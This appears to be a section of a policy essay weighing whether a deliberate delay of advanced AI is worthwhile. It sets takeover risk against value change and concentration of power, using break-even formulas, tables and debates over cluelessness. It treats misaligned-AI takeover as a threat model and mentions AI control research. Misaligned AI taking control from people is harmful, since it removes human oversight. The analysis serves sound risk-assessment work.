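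China might also catch up and still not try to lead. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that China is developing everything from chips to applications, but that its policymakers are not aiming for AGI. Forecasters are unsure whether China will catch up. One participant in the comments on *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* notes that the two sides disagree, but that neither is confident.

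If each country's chance of a decisive advantage in 2045 were the same as in 2035, but the risk of an American coup still fell to 7 percent, Taylor's inputs would give a risk of extreme concentration of about 19 percent, slightly lower than in 2035. China's growing influence therefore accounts for the entire fall in this component. Neither author gives the inputs needed to do the same calculation for starting values, which matter more.

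The blog Bayesian Investor argues that people who worry about democracy and authoritarianism should care less about which country develops superintelligence first. Its author thinks the industrial revolution's effects on political systems would have surprised experts living before it, and expects AI to be at least as disruptive. If a Chinese advantage in 2045 were no more likely than an American one to end in extreme concentration, the total risk under Taylor's inputs would be 6 percent instead of 27. But uncertainty about how regimes will change doesn't show that their starting points are irrelevant, and the argument depends on the assumption that AI will be fully aligned with at least one person.

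### A later date and a deliberate delay

MacAskill and Taylor compare worlds in which advanced AI happens to arrive at different times. In many of their later worlds, it arrives late because each improvement takes more time or money. The same difficulty also slows takeoff, which helps institutions keep up.

Halting AI by law doesn't make the remaining improvements harder, and chips keep accumulating during the halt. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo warns that if an agreement broke down, developers might race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. A delay could therefore bring the shift in power that MacAskill and Taylor associate with later dates, without the slower takeoff that partly makes up for it.

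Suppose a deliberate delay from 2027 to 2035 left the risk of an American coup at 22 percent instead of reducing it to 10 percent. On Taylor's inputs, the risk of extreme concentration in 2035 would then be 27 percent instead of 20 percent, and the total would be 0.25 instead of 0.27, still about a fifth higher than in 2027. The advantage could shrink further because slower takeoff also improves starting values and reflection, by amounts that neither author states.

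A delay can include measures to slow takeoff. Plan A would replace a sudden jump with gradual, supervised progress. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". This kind of delay resembles MacAskill and Taylor's later scenarios much more closely than a complete halt followed by a race would.

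A delay's effect on China's influence depends on which countries slow down. If only the United States stopped, China would have a chance to overtake it, though Kokotajlo thinks the effect would be limited because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. Under Plan A, both countries would slow down and publish their research so that others could catch up. Astral Codex Ten describes this as an enforced tie, which would suit China because it is currently behind.

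A tie would give China more influence but might prevent either country from dominating. If an agreement cut each country's chance of a decisive advantage in 2035 to 10 percent, the risk of extreme concentration would be 6 percent instead of 20, using Taylor's inputs. MacAskill and Taylor's figures for later dates don't account for such an agreement, so they may make a negotiated delay look worse than it would be.

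Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A would attract China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, China would see it as containment. So even if inspectors could verify everything, the two countries might find no terms that both prefer to racing.

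Plan A would also move superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, on either side of 2035, the year with the highest total. If the value of a future without takeover changes linearly between the dates MacAskill and Taylor consider, this delay would lower that value by 12 percent on Taylor's figures and raise it by 5 percent on MacAskill's. The comparison is rough, because their dates are for the automation of AI research, and superintelligence may come later. But the starting date matters a lot, since a ten-year delay from 2035 would lower the value by 48 percent on Taylor's figures and 37 percent on MacAskill's.

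If the risk of takeover in 2030 is 25 percent, a delay to 2040 would have to reduce it to about 15 percent to be worthwhile on Taylor's figures. On MacAskill's figures, the delay would be worthwhile even if the risk rose to 28 percent. Kokotajlo expects a much larger reduction, from above 50 percent to about 15 percent, which would justify the delay on either set of figures.

MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, suggests a far shorter pause. When AI crosses an agreed threshold, the United States should stop frontier development for one month and hold an international convention on how to govern what comes next. At the 4.5 percent yearly loss implied by his figures for 2035 to 2045, a one-month pause would reduce the future's value by about 0.4 percent. If the risk of takeover were 25 percent, the pause would have to lower it by only about 0.3 percentage points to offset this loss. Before 2035, when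 his totals are still rising, there would be no loss to offset.

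## Which assumptions change the answer

Every input to the break-even formula is a guess, and errors in some matter far more than errors in others. The example used here to compare them is a ten-year delay that cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20 percent to 10 percent. In this example, a future run by misaligned AI is worth a fifth as much as one under human control, so u is 0.2. There is also a 1 percent chance that something other than AI destroys everything during the ten years, which matches the 0.1 percent annual rate that Carlsmith uses for outside risk in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has shown that they would hold for a real delay.

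### One input at a time

Going ahead without delay is worth 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2), or 0.84. The delay is worth

0.99 × [0.9 × (1 − λ) + 0.1 × 0.2]

where 0.99 is the chance of getting through the decade. The two are equal when 0.9 × (1 − λ) is 0.84/0.99 − 0.02, or about 0.828. That makes the break-even shift 7.9 percent. The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Input changed | New value | Break-even shift |
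|---|---|---|
| None (base case) | | 7.9 percent |
| Risk reduction (Δ) | 1 point | −0.1 percent |
| Risk reduction (Δ) | 20 points | 15.2 percent |
| Value of a misaligned future (u) | 0.8 | 1.1 percent |
| Value of a misaligned future (u) | 0 | 10.2 percent |
| Risk without delay (p), with Δ still 10 points | 10 percent | 7.1 percent |
| Risk without delay (p), with Δ still 10 points | 50 percent | 12.3 percent |
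| Outside risk over the decade | 5 percent | 4.0 percent |
| Outside risk over the decade | None | 8.9 percent |

Over these ranges, Δ changes the break-even shift the most, by about 15 points, compared with 9 for u and about 5 each for p and outside risk.

If the delay lowers the risk by only one point, the break-even shift is slightly below zero, so delaying is worse than not delaying even if values do not change. The gain in safety is 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.0080, which is less than the 0.0085 loss from the outside risk. The delay has to remove about 1.06 points of risk before it can offset any loss from value change.

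The ranking depends on how wide a range each input gets. Δ comes first because people disagree about it much more than about outside risk, although outside risk matters slightly more per point. An extra point of outside risk lowers the break-even shift by 1.0 point, while an extra point of Δ raises it by only 0.8, because a takeover leaves a fifth of the value and the other disasters leave none. Someone who expects engineered pandemics to become very dangerous might reasonably put outside risk first. If outside risk exceeds 8.7 percent for the decade, the delay is a mistake unless values improve.

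Only the outside risk that advanced AI would have removed counts against a delay. Carlsmith thinks the years after safe superintelligence arrives could still be dangerous. If AI would have removed only half of the 1 percent risk, the break-even shift rises to 8.4 percent.

Even the sign of Δ can depend on what other countries do. Carlsmith imagines a race in which the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. Delaying therefore raises the risk by 10 points if the rival races on, but lowers it by 40 points if the rival delays too. He compares this to a stag hunt, a game in which each player wants to cooperate if the other will, and thinks it is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma.

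A ten-year delay may also be longer than anyone can enforce. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Algorithmic progress would probably slow during a pause, since fewer people would be working on it with fewer chips. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could maintain a pause for at least a few years, but is much more doubtful about decades. If he is right, most of the risk reduction has to happen early in the delay.

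Changing one input at a time can mislead when several are wrong. Halving Δ to five points lowers the break-even shift by 4.2 points, and raising u to 0.5 lowers it by 3.4. Making both changes leaves a break-even shift of 1.9 percent, not the 0.3 percent that adding the two reductions would suggest. The gain in safety is Δ multiplied by 1 − u, so raising u reduces the gain by less when Δ is small.

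The table shows how large a loss from value change can be before a delay stops being worthwhile, but the size of that loss is at least as uncertain. The figures MacAskill and Taylor gave for different arrival dates imply anything from a gain of 54 percent to a loss of 48 percent, a far wider range than the table's. How much of the change in values lasts can by itself determine whether a delay is worthwhile. If a permanent change would lose 20 percent of the future's value, the base-case delay is worthwhile only if less than about 40 percent of the change lasts.

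### When the gain and the loss come together

The formula multiplies the average chance of avoiding catastrophe by the average value of the future afterwards. This is correct only if a delay's effects on the two are unrelated.

Suppose that the risk without delay is 20 percent, u is 0, and there is no outside risk. Suppose also that we could be in either of two equally likely worlds. A delay would remove all the risk in only one of them, and it would lose 20 percent of the future's value through value change in only one of them. The result depends on whether these are the same world.

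| | World A | World B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Delay removes the risk in A and worsens values in B | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Delay does both in A and neither in B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The expected value of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far the two quantities rise and fall together. In both cases the average risk and the average loss are 10 percent, so the averages alone give 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The covariance is 0.01 when the gain and the loss fall in different worlds and −0.01 when they fall in the same one, so the correct values are 0.82 and 0.80.

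Worse values do more damage in a world that is sure to survive, because there is more future for them to affect. If the loss falls in the world that delay does not make safer, it has to reach 25 percent there to cancel the gain in safety. If both effects fall in the same world, 20 percent is enough. Using the averages gives 22 percent. The correction is much smaller than in the earlier example of well-run and badly run worlds, where the worlds differed before any delay began.

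The institutions that enforce a delay could link the two effects. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, names concentration of power as his main worry about restraining AI. A national regulator need not concentrate power much, because it could approve AI systems without controlling them, just as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any. But no neutral body has that authority over the United States and China, so effective restraint might require a single international project, or one country strong enough to impose its rules on everyone else. Inspectors can find data centres fairly easily, but stopping secret work on algorithms could take surveillance that Carlsmith calls "extremely scary".

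A regime strong enough to prevent a catastrophe might therefore also be strong enough to entrench whoever runs it, while a weak one would do neither, as the last row of the table shows. The row above it reflects a different link, in which the reduction in risk and the loss from value change occur in different scenarios. Suppose democratic countries slow down and nobody knows whether their rivals will join them. If the rivals join, the risk falls and the balance of power stays roughly the same. If they don't, the risk remains and authoritarian governments gain ground.

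A delay could also improve both factors at once. Carlsmith points out that unrestrained development may concentrate power in one company or government, and that extra time could help countries preserve their checks and balances. He doesn't estimate the net effect, but he warns people who favour restraint for the sake of alignment against assuming that it also helps prevent concentration of power.

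### Ending a delay early

So far, the delay has lasted ten years whatever happens. Starting again from the base case, suppose that ten years of delay is equally likely to leave values unchanged or to reduce the future's value by 20 percent, and that after two years everyone can see which is happening.

A delay that must last the full ten years is worth 0.82, less than the 0.84 from going ahead, because the average loss of 10 percent of the future's value exceeds the break-even loss of 7.9 percent. The result changes if people can stop after two years when values are getting worse. If the effects build up evenly, the delay will have removed two points of risk by then and lost 4 percent of the future's value. Stopping at that point gives a future worth 0.82, compared with 0.73 from continuing. If values hold steady, people continue for the full ten years and get 0.91. The average is 0.87, so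 a delay with the option to stop is better than going ahead.

The benefit comes from responding to events, not from the delay being short. A two-year delay that always ended on schedule would be worth 0.838, very slightly less than no delay.

All this assumes that people would end the delay if values worsened. In the example, the delay is worthwhile only if the chance that they would do so is above 41 percent. There is good reason to doubt that they would, because the people deciding will be the ones whose values have changed, and they will probably not think their values are worse. If the delay has given them new powers of surveillance or control over computing, they also have something to lose by ending it.

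Some past moratoriums were lifted, while others led to permanent shutdowns. Biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them within a couple of years under agreed safety rules. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month suspension of its plans to keep nuclear plants running longer, and it went on to close every reactor.

Carlsmith wants any restraint on AI to include a procedure for "greenlighting", or approving the next stage of development once it is safe enough. Within one country, a company could submit its evidence to a regulator that keeps it confidential. Greenlighting is much harder between rival countries, because American officials would assume that anything they showed an international body would soon reach China. The countries could share their research freely, which would erase the leader's advantage, or they could stop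 development without agreeing on how to restart it.

He also suggests sunset clauses, under which the institutions that enforce a delay expire by default. These make it harder for a government to keep its new powers through inaction, though it could still vote to renew them. He argues against demanding formal proof of safety before development resumes, since each year of waiting brings losses and that standard may never be met.

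If the delay never ended, the loss could be far greater than any discussed so far. In the base case, if values don't change and a permanent ban would leave a future worth nothing, an 8 percent chance that the ten-year delay becomes permanent is enough to cancel its benefit. Zero is a harsh score, since humanity would still be alive and could lift the ban after a century or two. If the future under a ban is worth 0.5 instead, the chance would have to be about 17 percent to cancel the benefit.

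### Whether to rely on guesses at all

Many people would object that numbers like these shouldn't guide decisions. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett notes that almost nobody would accept a devastating war because someone had calculated that it would bring enormous benefits over the next billion years. He thinks people reject such arguments because they know nobody can see that far ahead, not because they don't care about future generations. He would judge AI policy by its effects over the coming decades, the only ones we can predict with any reliability.

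Dropping the long-run effects removes λ from the comparison, but whether to delay still depends on how much risk the delay removes. Carlsmith puts the yearly death rate of people now alive at about 0.75 percent. The estimates here assume, generously to AI, that it would prevent all ordinary deaths as soon as it arrived safely, and that a takeover would kill everyone. If AI arrives now, the average person alive today has an 80 percent chance of surviving its arrival. With the base-case delay, that chance is 0.9 × 0.928 × 0.99, or about 83 percent. If the delay removes only one percentage point of risk, it is 74 percent. Barnett favours acceleration partly because he thinks a delay would remove very little risk, and on these figures that belief matters more than his doubts about billion-year forecasts.

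In the comments on Barnett's essay, Charlie Guthmann argues that how far ahead we can predict depends on the question. Someone who had never seen a rainforest couldn't name its animals, but could guess that they eat and drink. An observer five million years ago could not have predicted much about the human world, but might have guessed that chimpanzees would fare badly in it. Guthmann also objects that Barnett treats AI's harms as unknown but takes its benefits for granted. Guthmann recalls that new drugs take at least seven years to win approval, and adds that much ill health comes from habits people already know are bad for them. If AI saved fewer lives than Barnett expects, delaying it would do less harm, even by his own near-term test.

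David Denkenberger, another commenter, replies that ignoring the long run also assumes something about it. A takeover would lack astronomical consequences only if a future run by AI were worth almost exactly as much as one run by humans, and an exact tie is very unlikely. Barnett returns to his argument that preventing a takeover would only postpone the loss of human control. Denkenberger thinks humans probably will lose control eventually, but he argues that even a 1 percent chance of keeping it makes the stakes astronomical.

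Denkenberger's reply also applies to value change, since a 1 percent chance that a shift in human values lasts would have astronomical stakes too. Multiplying both effects by 0.01 doesn't change the break-even shift. The reply is therefore a reason to take the long run seriously, but not a reason for or against delay.

A vast effect that could be good or bad need not change a decision. Greaves (2016) argues in *Cluelessness* that if we have no idea whether an act's unforeseeable effects are good or bad, they add nothing to the difference in expected value, and we can disregard them. For example, helping someone across the road might change who is born a century from now, but so might not helping. Her argument does not cover cases where we have specific reasons to expect systematic effects in both directions and can't tell how to weigh them. Value change during a delay is such a case, because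 there are some reasons to expect authoritarian states to gain influence and others to expect institutions and moral thinking to improve.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, draws the more radical conclusion that impartial concern for everyone gives us no reason to choose any action over any other. DiGiovanni argues that to prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to think that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would expect it to do more good. We have no such reason if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse. According to DiGiovanni, our understanding of how any action affects the whole future is that coarse, partly because many relevant possibilities have never occurred to us. DiGiovanni also denies that the unknown effects cancel out, because not knowing whether they are good or bad overall doesn't make them exactly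 balanced.

In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) replaces single estimates with ranges, and counts one option as better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every reasonable set of estimates. One example is research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. Such research might lower the chance of a permanent AI takeover by two percentage points, or raise it by one if it made companies complacent. DiGiovanni acknowledges that these numbers are invented, but says any narrower range would be even more arbitrary.

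If the starting risk stays at 20 percent and the outside risk at 1 percent, while Δ ranges from 1 to 10 points, u from 0 to 0.8, and λ from −5 to 5 percent, the delay could lower the value of the future by as much as 0.05 or raise it by as much as 0.14. Because the effect could go either way, neither delaying nor going ahead is better under DiGiovanni's rule.

The need for such wide ranges is disputed. DiGiovanni quotes Greaves and MacAskill, who don't think any reasonable set of probabilities would make work on AI risk nearly worthless. They can accept some imprecision because their case for longtermism doesn't depend on a single estimate.

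An all-or-nothing rule may also discard useful information. Magnus Vinding, a winner of an essay contest for replies to DiGiovanni, proposes degrees of preference instead (Aldred 2026, *Results cluelessness critiques competition*). His example formula divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' expected-value ranges by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. A score of 1 means that the ranges just stop overlapping.

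With the ranges above, going ahead is worth 0.80 to 0.96 and delaying 0.76 to 1.01, so delay scores about 0.04, a barely detectable preference. But this calculation allows u to be high for one option and low for the other, when it must be the same for both. One of the judges suggests using the midpoint of the differences between the options instead. These differences run from −0.05 to 0.14, with a midpoint of about 0.04 and a half-width of 0.09, which makes a noticeably stronger case for delay. Either result would change with different ranges, and a judge doubts that anyone can say where reasonable ranges end.

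The contest's three judges, who included DiGiovanni, reported that the essays had not significantly changed their minds. The winning entry more modestly suggests that we can at least discard options that are not best under any reasonable estimate. A delay with no way to end it might be one of these. If we could add a reliable way to end it without giving anything up, the delay would be at least as good on every estimate in the ranges above. DiGiovanni could reply that adding one might have effects nobody has thought of.

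Cluelessness undermines the impartial case for delaying as much as the case for going ahead, so it doesn't make going ahead the default. DiGiovanni thinks people can still act on other values, such as honesty and compassion, and that those who set aside the effects they are clueless about should arguably focus on the near term. They would then face Barnett's question about people now alive, where the delay is the better choice if it reduces risk by ten percentage points but not if it reduces risk by only one.
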